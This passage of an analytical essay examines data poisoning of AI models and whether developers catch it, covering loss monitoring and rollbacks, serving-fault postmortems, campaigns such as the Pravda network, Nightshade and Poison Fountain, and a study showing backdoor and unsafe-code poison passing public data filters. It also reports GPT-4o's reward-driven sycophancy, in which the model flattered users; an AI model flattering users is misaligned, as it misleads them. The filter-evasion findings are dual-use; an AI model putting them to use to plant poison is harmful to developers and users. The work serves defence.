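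Developers have since automated much of this work. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes six models and publishes their data, code and training logs. The largest has 375 billion weights, about 23 billion of them active for any one token, and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, and a program checked the most recent losses every 30 minutes. If the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeded 1.2 at least once, the program returned the run to the last checkpoint before the trouble began. A looser rule, with five steps and thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, only alerted the engineers.

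These thresholds show roughly what such a program would catch. Late in the first phase of pretraining, the loss averaged 0.88. If random tokens then started to appear in the data, the model's average loss on them could not fall below about 12.4, because it chooses among about 250,000 tokens. If they made up 1% of every batch, the overall loss would rise to about 1.0, enough to trigger an alert. At 3%, it would pass 1.2 and trigger a rollback. Yet Ru and colleagues found that even 5% random tokens hardly harmed a small model. The program would therefore react strongly to crude poison that does little damage but barely react to fluent false text, because the model predicts such text about as well as any other page.

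Regular benchmark tests can reveal drops in accuracy that the loss does not show. During midtraining of the K2 model with 3.7 billion weights, its score fell by about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and by about 15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The loss did not spike, so an engineer who watched only the loss would have missed the drop. Both scores recovered by the next tested checkpoint and ended up higher than before, so rolling the run back at once would have been unnecessary.

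Developers also record the gradient norm, which measures how sharply the loss on a batch changes as the weights change. Ettinger and colleagues publish it alongside the loss for both sizes of Olmo 3. For the largest K2 model, the norm gave a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike, too late to give much warning.

### Why a spike is a poor guide to bad data

Bad data does cause some spikes. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early ones to sequences with almost no variety, such as a single token repeated throughout. The Mellum2 team also found duplicated text because the loss dipped at 16 regular points in each phase of training. Its software had placed identical samples together when sorting the data, and a model predicts repeated text easily. An attacker who posted many copies of one document could cause the same dips, but random shuffling would hide them.

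Other spikes have no connection to particular data. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes a family of chemistry models whose developers looked for bad examples behind their spikes and found none. The spikes appeared under several random orderings of the data, and the developers prevented them by changing the model's design and a setting of the training algorithm. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), researchers training a model with 162 million weights skipped every batch whose loss was far above the recent average, but the spikes came back later. The researchers suspect that the weights and the state of the training algorithm had become unstable, and that skipping batches did not fix this.

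In *K2-Horizon*, the loss of the largest model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The team repeatedly restarted from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and the loss nearly always spiked between steps 199,538 and 199,542. When the team restarted from step 196,000 instead, the run passed the same point without trouble. If restarts from both checkpoints used the same batches in the same order, the data alone cannot have caused the spike, even though it looked at first like a clear case of a bad batch.

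A spike also does not necessarily cause lasting damage. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), on the training of the Ling models, separates narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push benchmark scores close to random guessing. The developers of *BioMatrix* (2026), a model for biology, compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike on held-out data and found no meaningful loss of quality.

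When the Ling team's software detects a spike, it skips that weight update and puts the same data back at random into later batches. This method makes sense if the spike came from an unlucky combination of the data and the model's state at the time, but if poisoned documents caused the spike, the method would return them to training.

The timing of a spike doesn't help much in detecting tampering either. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that most spikes in the K2 team's previous model came in the first 40% of training. In five of the six newer models, spikes were spread much more evenly, possibly because the team kept the learning rate at its peak for longer. An engineer therefore can't treat a late spike as a sign of tampering.

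### Testing a source before training on it

Short trials before the main run, like the Olmo team's, let a developer catch a harmful source with less computing. *KletterMix* (2026), which presents a collection of German text, gives another example. Its developers started five runs from the same checkpoint of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model and changed only how much of an existing dataset they replaced with the new text. Each run used eight chips and had a budget of 12 billion tokens. Any difference in scores must come from the data or chance.

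Such trials are cheap. Pretraining the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 cost about $350 per billion tokens, at $2 per chip-hour. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so a 12-billion-token trial on a 7-billion-weight model would cost a little under $1,000 at the same efficiency.

A small trial can still mislead a developer checking for poisoning, because a source that looks helpful in the trial can be the worse choice for a large model. For *K2-Horizon*, the team compared three mixtures of the same sources. In models with 1.5 billion weights, the mixture richest in instructions and worked answers averaged 40.5 on 13 benchmarks, against 36.6 for the one richest in web text. The team then trained 33 models of up to 1.5 billion weights on each mixture and used them to forecast scores at full scale. At 31 billion weights, the forecast reversed the order, with 57.4 for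 the web-heavy mixture and 55.1 for the instruction-heavy one. The team followed the forecast, which extrapolates to models about 20 times larger than any in the fit, and did not check it by training the rejected mixtures at full size.

Trials are also uninformative if the data contains the test answers. The K2 team searched for text that matched benchmark questions and removed 88,625 documents. But it trained on most of its roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text without checking that the answers were right, because a solution with a wrong result still contains many correct steps. Its filters removed text that was cut off or kept repeating itself, so a few false claims in otherwise good prose would easily pass.

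### Tracing and removing a harmful source

Suppose a developer adds 16 new data sources halfway through a run, and benchmark scores then fall over several weeks. The loss never spikes, so the developer has no suspect batch to skip.

The developer would first repeat the tests on neighbouring checkpoints, since a single low score may be a passing dip like the one in the 3.7-billion-weight K2 model. If the decline is real, the developer would go back to a checkpoint from before the change and train two short branches, each with eight of the 16 new sources and familiar text in place of the other eight. If only one branch declines, the developer would split its eight sources into two groups of four and repeat the test. Isolating one source this way takes four rounds, or eight short runs. With 10 billion tokens per run and a model of 7 billion weights, the search would cost about $6,000 at Olmo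 3's prices.

The developer can then inspect the source, drop or filter it, and resume the main run from the earlier checkpoint. This is much easier if the developer has recorded which documents went into each batch.

For the search to work, the harm has to appear within a short run, be large enough to stand out from chance, and come mainly from one source. Poison scattered over all 16 sources would harm both branches equally. If the poison was in the data from the start, no clean checkpoint exists. Developers may also leave a fault in place after finding it. The Mellum2 team kept its duplicates because removing them from the prepared data was technically difficult.

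### What a discarded run costs

How much money a bad source wastes depends on when it entered, when the developer noticed, and which checkpoints still exist. If t is the time at which the developer stops the run and c is the time of the last checkpoint saved before the bad data entered, then

cost of lost computing = (t − c) × price per hour.

At $2 per chip per hour, Olmo 3's 1,024 chips cost $2,048 per hour, or about $49,000 per day. The first phase of pretraining used them for about 40 days. The table covers a hypothetical case in which a bad data source entered halfway through, on day 20.

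| When the developer notices | Loss with a checkpoint from day 20 | Loss without a usable checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours later | $12,000 and 6 hours | $1.0 million and 20 days |
| 1 week later | $340,000 and 7 days | $1.3 million and 27 days |
| At the end of the phase | $980,000 and 20 days | $2.0 million and 40 days |

If the computing cost $100 million over the same 40 days, the losses with a checkpoint would be about $600,000 after six hours and $50 million at the end. These figures exclude the staff time and extra experiments needed to find the cause.

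Checkpoints are very effective against faults that engineers notice quickly. For the largest K2 model, 250 steps were less than a thousandth of the run. The team deleted most old checkpoints to save storage but usually kept one every 5,000 steps, or about 1% of the run, so even a fault found late would not have forced it to start again. During pretraining, the team rolled this model back 40 times by more than 250 steps. The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens. At Olmo 3's price per unit of computation, those steps would cost roughly $37,000, though models of K2's type often use chips less efficiently.

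So premise 3, that the developer can discard the run cheaply enough, holds well for sudden faults. It holds less well for poison spread evenly through the data, because no checkpoint is clean and the developer may not notice until training ends. Spreading the poison evenly also works best for an attacker who wants to waste the developer's money.

### Faults in serving Claude

After a company trains a model, its serving software passes each request to a computer, calculates the probabilities of possible next tokens and picks one. A serving fault can make the answers worse without changing the model's weights.

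Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults in the company's Claude models. From 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised the share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. From 25 August, a configuration error occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code. Software released at about the same time exposed a third bug, which sometimes discarded the most probable next token.

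Users noticed the problem first and began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. It corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, reported measures against all three faults. Anthropic finished distributing the routing correction on 18 September.

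Anthropic admits its evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Until late August, the routing fault could have lowered average accuracy by at most 0.8 points, a drop that a comparison on separate samples of 10,000 questions would not reliably detect.

A few users had much better evidence because they received one poor answer after another. Once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, later messages in the conversation tended to go there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the fault had at least one message misrouted. In response, Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations, promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve users, and added a test for unexpected characters.

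A similar problem followed in 2026, this time in the product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. Its tests had shown slightly worse results, which it accepted. It reversed the decision on 7 April, after users objected.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made Claude Code discard earlier reasoning again and again in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It corrected this on 10 April.
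- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, and withdrew it on 20 April because it harmed the model's programming.

Each change affected different users at different times. At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' use of the tool reproduced the problems. Meanwhile, some customers cancelled their subscriptions, and an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", Fortune (2026) reported.

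The short-answer instruction is the most useful case for judging accuracy tests. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the instructions to see what each one did, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. A large test can detect a drop of that size, so the choice of tests probably mattered more than how long the testing lasted. Anthropic now plans to run broad evaluations for every change to these instructions, release risky changes gradually, and have more employees use the same version as the public.

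### Training changes that passed the tests

OpenAI has described two cases where training itself changed a model's behaviour. Both involved reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

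Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

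OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, users' feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

A larger A/B test might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision, because many people like flattery and the test measured what they liked. The case also resembles behavioural poisoning in that ratings from outsiders helped change what the model learned, although nobody intended the result. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release tests and says that behavioural problems can block a release even when the other scores are good.

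The second case was mostly harmless but lasted much longer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in tone. A safety researcher who had noticed a few such mentions asked the investigators to count them. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. OpenAI did not find the increase especially alarming.

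The mentions increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found the source. The reward signal used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of all mentions of goblins, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

During training, mentions of the creatures rose by almost the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy personality's instructions. OpenAI also found many examples containing the words in the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company knew the cause. It retired the personality in March 2026, about four months after first measuring the habit. It also removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. For GPT-5.5, it had to add an instruction to Codex,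 its programming tool, to suppress mentions of the creatures.

No benchmark score fell, because an unnecessary mention of a goblin doesn't make an answer wrong. A preference for one company's products could spread the same way, from rewarded answers into the next model's training data, and would be harder to recognise than a strange word. However, the spread beyond the Nerdy personality could help a defender, because behaviour that appears outside its intended setting is easier to notice.

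### Which losses developers are shown to catch

The best-documented cases of developers catching bad runs involve sudden changes. Automatic monitoring can respond within about half an hour when the training loss rises by a tenth or more, and a collapse in benchmark scores is hard to overlook at the next test. The loss curve alone would not reveal a slow drop of one or two points during pretraining, but the developer can find it if a trial isolates the data responsible.

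After release, Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests missed faults that affected a small share of requests, a 3% drop on one kind of evaluation, and changes in tone and habit. None of the four accounts describes a training fault that lowered accuracy broadly and reached the public. The accounts are therefore consistent with premise 2 for large, general losses, but they give reason to doubt it for small or uneven ones.

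User complaints helped expose the problem in all four cases. They guard against broad damage by limiting how long a poor model stays in use, but they offer little protection against a backdoor whose trigger only the attacker uses.

The public record is also incomplete. Anthropic says that it does not usually share this much technical detail, and all four accounts came after users had already complained. A company that discards a bad run before release has little reason to announce it. Unusually, the K2 team reported the spikes on branches it abandoned as well as those in the finished models. Without similar records from the largest companies, outsiders cannot estimate how often those companies' tests catch a damaged model.

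## What actual attackers and protesters have done

Anthropic's and OpenAI's faults were accidents, but the argument's fifth premise, that attackers want the results that narrow attacks produce, depends on what people do when they interfere on purpose. Some of them wanted money or influence and needed the system to keep working for everyone else. Others wanted to damage it as a protest, for amusement or for unknown reasons.

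### Training data and search results

News reports often call any manipulated chatbot answer poisoning, even when the cause is a false web page rather than training data. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question, and the software adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input, a process called retrieval. A false page can change an answer this way without changing the model's weights, and the effect ends when the search stops returning the page. Poisoned training data changes the weights, so the developer has to retrain the model, at least in part, to undo the damage.

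If an answer links to a false page or describes something that supposedly happened after training ended, the model probably retrieved the claim from the web. The best check is to ask the same question with web search switched off. If the model still repeats the false claim, it probably learned the claim in training.

### Spammers and Gmail's filter

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users, who can report messages as spam or mark those in the spam folder as legitimate. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote that advanced groups of spammers regularly tried to mislead the filter by marking huge amounts of spam as legitimate. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

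The filter uses these reports as training labels, so this was data poisoning in the strict sense. The spammers wanted to reach people's inboxes, and they would have lost their audience if the filter had become so bad that people abandoned Gmail.

### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots comes from Pravda, a Moscow-based group of websites. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported on it in March 2025. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, NewsGuard found that about 150 sites had published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly copied from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. In NewsGuard's tests, chatbots repeated Pravda's narratives a third of the time.

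The researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" inferred from the network's design that it writes for machines. In the American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, they explain that the sites were so hard for people to use that automated readers seemed to be the main audience. A passage from their original report, quoted in Techdirt's *Automated 'Pravda' Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*, names both search engine crawlers and the programs that collect text for training.

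Later accounts often mention only training. The Alliance for Securing Democracy wrote that the articles end up in chatbots' training data, and Meduza's headline, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), makes the same claim. But the NewsGuard statement that Meduza quotes refers to chatbots' "retrieved data".

Most tests since then also suggest that the false claims come from retrieval. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a study in a Harvard journal, put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. The chatbots rarely cited Kremlin-linked sources and agreed with false claims even less often. The few links to Pravda sites came almost entirely from narrow questions that closely matched the network's stories, on topics mainstream news had not covered. The study calls these gaps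 in coverage data voids. In a small informal test published by UTS (2025), an Australian university, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims from NewsGuard's prompts and linked to fact-checkers.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement with NewsGuard, because a chatbot that finds only one side of a story online will often repeat it. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. On contested subjects, both models repeated disputed or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers.

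In the largest test, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026, *LLM grooming, measured*) analysed 18,263 answers to ordinary election questions from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The Pravda network accounted for 1% of these citations, and most of the rest led to openly Russian state media and institutions. The share did not rise before the election, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame how the assistants choose sources. According to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, chatbots cited the network in two of 30 queries by the German broadcaster NDR, although the network's German site had published more than 800,000 articles in three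 years.

None of this rules out an effect on training. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe training a model with 30 billion weights on text in 34 European languages. They blacklisted propaganda sites but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. They then sorted that text into 200 topics and deleted those with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents. Propaganda therefore does reach the collections that developers train on, and removing it can also remove honest writing on the same subjects.

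If each of the 3.6 million articles contained 300 tokens, a year's output would be about 1.1 billion tokens, or 0.02% of a training set the size of Olmo 3's. Graf and colleagues shifted a base model's preference between companies with a twentieth of that share, though clean fine-tuning removed most of the shift. Most of the network's text is copied and developers remove duplicates, so much less of it would probably remain in a training set. The evidence supports an effect on search results, but an effect on any model's weights is possible but unproven.

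### Other campaigns for gain or influence

Companies use similar methods. Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that sellers of peptides, a group of compounds that includes weight-loss drugs, were spamming a Reddit forum to influence AI answers. The forum's moderators told Jacobs, in *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, that a company starts a popular discussion, such as whether vitamin D is worth taking, and then mentions its brand in the replies through accounts that look like ordinary members.

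Governments have paid for such work too. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* cites a Guardian report on a fake American think tank whose website published more than half a million words in nine days to make chatbots argue for Israel. A researcher cited in the article says the advertising firm that created the site received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts.

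Leaked documents show that some operators also intend to influence training data. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on a Kremlin operation called Project 2026. Its plans included reference websites for developers to scrape into training datasets, and an operation aimed at Germany called for more than 200,000 web pages. The documents are evidence of intent, but they do not show that any model learned the material.

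All these actors want favourable answers on a few subjects from a chatbot that people otherwise trust, as the fifth premise predicts. But they can often get those answers without poisoning a model. According to Krytyka Polityczna's *To głupsze, niż myślisz. Tak manipuluje się twoim chatbotem*, researchers at Cornell found that as few as 13 words on a site such as Reddit could make an AI agent repeat a planted claim, especially if the words resembled the user's question. A retrieval attack can work within days, and the attacker can see the result and try again. Someone who poisons training data may wait months for the next model and never learn whether the attack worked. This could be one reason the record contains so few confirmed attacks on a large model's training data for profit.

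### Tay and the ByteDance intern

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from conversations, on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day, users had it posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it. The company blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users. They had no agreed statement of aims, but they plainly wanted the posts to be offensive, so a change too subtle to notice would not have served their purpose.

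Tay is weaker evidence about data poisoning than its fame suggests. It wrote some of its worst posts because users told it to repeat their words, which requires no learning. It also picked up material after release, which Microsoft's pre-launch tests could not catch.

The case with the clearest damage to a training run involved an insider. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It rejected online claims that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. Press reports on the lawsuit described altered code, so the sabotage probably didn't involve data poisoning. The case still shows that an insider may try to ruin training as a whole and may not need poisoned data to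 do it.

### Nightshade

Artists who object to companies training on their pictures can use Nightshade, a tool from researchers at the University of Chicago. It makes small changes to an image that people barely notice but that mislead text-to-image models trained on it. For example, it can give a picture of a dog features that the model associates with cats. After training on enough of these pictures, the model draws something like a cat when a user asks for a dog.

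Nightshade, a protest tool, benefits from a narrow target for the same reason as other attacks. It attacks one concept at a time because even a huge dataset contains few pictures of most things. Suppose a developer has 100 million captioned pictures, of which 2,000 show hot-air balloons. Adding 100 poisoned balloon pictures would alter only about one in a million pictures in the dataset, but nearly 5% of the balloon pictures. Poisoning 5% of the whole dataset would take more than 5 million pictures.

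*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites results showing that fewer than 100 poisoned images can corrupt one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image model. It also cites a figure of 250,000 downloads for the poisoning tool Nightshade in its first five days. Nightshade's inventors found in experiments that attacks on many separate concepts could together damage a model's general ability to generate images. If many artists each poison the subjects they draw, broad damage could build up without anyone having to poison a fixed share of the whole dataset.

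Those are laboratory results. Nobody outside the companies knows how many altered pictures have reached a commercial training set. Zhang and colleagues cite later studies in which protections of this kind weakened when developers adapted their training or simply enlarged the images. Artists have both hopes and doubts about these protections, and 77% of 252 Reddit threads that discussed Nightshade contained scepticism.

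Like other narrow attacks, this one could leave the developer's average test scores almost unchanged. That is a weakness for an artist who wants the company to notice, because the company might then learn of the damage only from users' complaints.

### Poison Fountain and the Reddit poisoners

Poison Fountain has a much broader target. Zhang and colleagues date its release to December 2025, and it drew press attention in January 2026. Its website cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about AI and, as Futurism reported, includes the statement "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A member told The Register that the people behind it work for major American AI companies.

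The service produces faulty text and code on request. Website owners set up their servers to send this material to AI companies' crawlers. The project does not choose a subject or plant a trigger, so by its stated aim it is an attempt at availability poisoning.

Much of the project depends on one developer, who wrote 54% of the posts with a known author in the project's Reddit forum and released 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026. Site owners did not have to update anything, because their servers passed requests to a central address. Other forum members mostly promoted the service, discussed it or questioned whether it worked.

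Another Reddit community is larger and uses a less technical method. Its members post absurd news stories written like genuine reports. It started only in January but has 46,000 followers, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). In one coordinated effort, members claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after the vice president bit him. When users asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether the president was dead, its AI summary repeated the date and cause of death.

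This is the clearest measured success of any protest here, but the posts probably affected search results rather than a model's training. The story concerned an event in June, and by mid-August the false summary had appeared and gone. DuckDuckGo relies on other companies' models, according to Krytyka Polityczna, so the posters would have had to get the claim into one of those companies' training runs within weeks. Their posts may still enter later training data. A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that the company had taken no action against the community because the posts were clearly satire.

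### Testing protest tools against data filters

Zhang and colleagues traced the output of protest tools from the websites that serve it towards the datasets developers train on. They began with 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities about AI and found 3,312 that proposed, shared or seriously discussed an action against AI. Only 151 of these, or 4.6%, concerned data poisoning. They counted tools like Nightshade separately, as image cloaking, and these were much more popular.

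They then chose three tools that produce text or code:

- **Poison Fountain.** The team collected 2,000 responses from the live service in August 2026. About half were text and half were code.
- **Nepenthes.** This is a tarpit, a maze of linked pages meant to waste a crawler's time. A simple program fills the pages by choosing each word according to which words followed the previous ones in a sample text. The team generated 2,000 pages from books and 2,000 from web text.
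- **Iocaine.** This tarpit produces pages of titles, links and strings of words. The team generated 2,000 of them.

Three team members checked 322 documents from Poison Fountain by hand and found a serious defect in 68%, such as broken logic, a false fact or misuse of a programming library. One program stored an empty value whenever it had real data to store. The team did not check ordinary code, so the audit doesn't show how often programmers make such mistakes by accident.

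The team ran the material, along with genuine text and code, through four public sets of filters. Three were used for the web-text datasets FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline, and the fourth for the code model StarCoder2. The table shows the percentage of each kind of text that passed.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 |
| Nepenthes, from books | 5.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
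| Nepenthes, from web text | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Iocaine | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3 | 55.3 | 0.2 |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8 | 79.6 | 1.2 |

Poison Fountain's text passed two of the three sets of filters more often than unfiltered web pages did, partly because only 28% of the unfiltered pages were in English. Most of the poison that failed broke a rule requiring most words to contain a letter. The text imitates technical manuals, which are full of symbols and numbers, and the same rule removed an even larger share of genuine manuals. No filter removed any of the text for making false claims.

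The two tarpits failed for different reasons. Iocaine's pages have almost no connected prose, so general quality rules rejected nearly two-thirds of them. Nepenthes passed those rules because its nonsense has the same mix of words and symbols as real writing, but a different later step caught most of it in each filtering pipeline: FineWeb's own quality filter, a C4 rule about punctuation at the end of lines, and a DCLM-baseline classifier trained to recognise good pages.

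Small changes in format could determine whether most of a tarpit's pages passed FineWeb's filters. Of the pages from a blogger's home-made tarpit that were in a public web archive, 69% passed. When the team rebuilt the tarpit's page format with new nonsense text, 92% passed, but only 16% did after they removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs.

StarCoder2's filters check whether a file looks like a normal program. They let through 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the hand-checked code that passed, 65% was defective, almost the same share as before filtering.

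Watching the training loss would probably not help either, because Poison Fountain's text is easy to predict. The team measured its median perplexity at 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb's text.

The team also tested three published attacks known to work. The first adds a rare word to film reviews to plant a backdoor. The second, TrojanPuzzle, teaches a programming assistant to suggest unsafe code. The third teaches a chatbot to obey harmful requests that contain a secret word. In all three attacks, the share of poisoned examples that passed was within 6.4 percentage points of the share for their clean originals, and in the chatbot attack the poisoned examples sometimes passed at a higher rate. A perplexity filter caught some of the altered reviews, but none of the public datasets uses one.

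That comparison shows that general quality filters can't recognise poison. It is weaker evidence of how easily an outsider could carry out these attacks, because developers usually add film reviews and examples of good chatbot answers during fine-tuning, when they would not run filters designed for web pages.

### How much protest material gets through

Poison has to be collected before it can pass a filter. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many training datasets draw on. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three addresses that Reddit users had disclosed. Of these, 495 came from Nepenthes, 55 from the blogger's tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. Another 4,353 came from the two websites of Iocaine's developer, which nobody had disclosed in the posts.

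The team also searched more than 443 million documents from FineWeb, a finished dataset, and found one Nepenthes page, from 2025. One sentence on the page described the Red Sox playing the Dutch. FineWeb's language filter had classified the page as English with 98.5% confidence.

These quantities are tiny compared with the amounts that caused measurable broad damage in experiments. If Poison Fountain's 14 documents had 2,000 tokens each, they would total 28,000 tokens. Five percent of a dataset the size of Olmo 3's would be about ten million times as many, and Ru and colleagues found that making 5% of the training data random tokens hardly harmed a small model. Plausible but wrong code may do more harm per token than gibberish, because it resembles the code a model is supposed to learn from, but nothing suggests that it is millions of times more harmful.

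In the experiment behind the 250-document figure, every document taught the model the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain makes a new document for every request, each with its own mistakes, so the model has no single behaviour to learn. Centrum.cz presents 250 as the number of documents needed to get information into a model, but the experiment does not show how many Poison Fountain would need.

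The count has important gaps. AI companies run their own crawlers and don't publish what those collect, so Poison Fountain may have reached them far more often than Common Crawl. All three disclosed addresses belonged to the tools' own developers, and the one independent Poison Fountain site that the team checked had no record in the archive. StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories, so the 93.6% matters only if someone uploads the poison there, which a tool called Slopinator already does automatically.

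The team did not train a model on any of the material, so the study measures delivery and gives no evidence of damage. They also did not test any company's private filters, which may include checks that the public ones lack.

### The protesters' case

Protesters have had little success in breaking large models, but many of them have other aims. Nightshade's inventors say they want to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive, so that companies find it worthwhile to pay artists. To do that, the poison only has to be common enough that developers must spend money looking for it or avoid pictures that might be poisoned.

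Tarpits waste crawlers' resources more directly. Zhang and colleagues sent a crawler to an ordinary test site and to the tarpit Iocaine. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests, but it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit in Iocaine when the team stopped it at 1,500 requests. A company can limit how much its crawler fetches from each site, but the crawler may then miss pages on large genuine sites.

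Filtering also burdens developers because it can discard useful text. The rule that removed most of Poison Fountain's text also removed almost all the genuine technical documentation, so a developer has to either lose that documentation or relax the rule and let in more poison. Poison Fountain's supporters could reasonably count either result as pressure on the company, even if no model ever gets worse.

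Poison Fountain's members want more than a fair price. They argue that regulation can't be enough because the technology is already available worldwide. "What's left is weapons," one member told The Register, as quoted by Futurism. For someone who holds this view, a wasted training run is a success, so N is high in the payoff model.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that large companies clean their data carefully, while hospitals, banks and public agencies often use narrower datasets with fewer checks. Poison meant for a rich company could therefore do most of its harm elsewhere. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that models are often easy to manipulate but doubts that manipulating them counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

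Site owners who only want to keep their work out of training can block AI crawlers, which is simpler than poisoning their data. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, had chosen to do so. Poisoning makes more sense against companies that ignore requests not to crawl, or for people who also want to punish the companies.

The protesters need publicity to recruit site owners and deter companies, but developers can block any address the protesters make public. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers watch the protesters' communities.

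### What the record can and cannot show

Some people do attempt general damage. Poison Fountain openly aims at it, and ByteDance accused an employee of sabotaging training from inside. Outsiders who try it seem to achieve little, since none of these cases shows that an outsider's poison measurably lowered the overall quality of a large language model. That could change if protest tools spread, or if their developers learn to write more harmful poison.

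The fifth premise holds for spammers, advertisers and propagandists, who need a working system, but not for Poison Fountain or the people who attacked Tay. Nightshade's users fall in between, because they use narrow attacks hoping to pressure a whole industry.

Counting known cases can't show which kind of attack is more common. Protesters announce their attacks before anyone knows whether they work, while a criminal with a working backdoor has a strong reason to keep quiet. As a hypothetical example, suppose that attackers carried out 100 broad and 100 narrow attacks, and that developers noticed 95 of the broad ones and 10 of the narrow ones. If developers disclosed a tenth of what they noticed, the public would hear of about ten broad attacks and one narrow attack, even though both kinds were equally common.

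Some broad attacks are probably missing as well, since companies rarely report the runs they discard.

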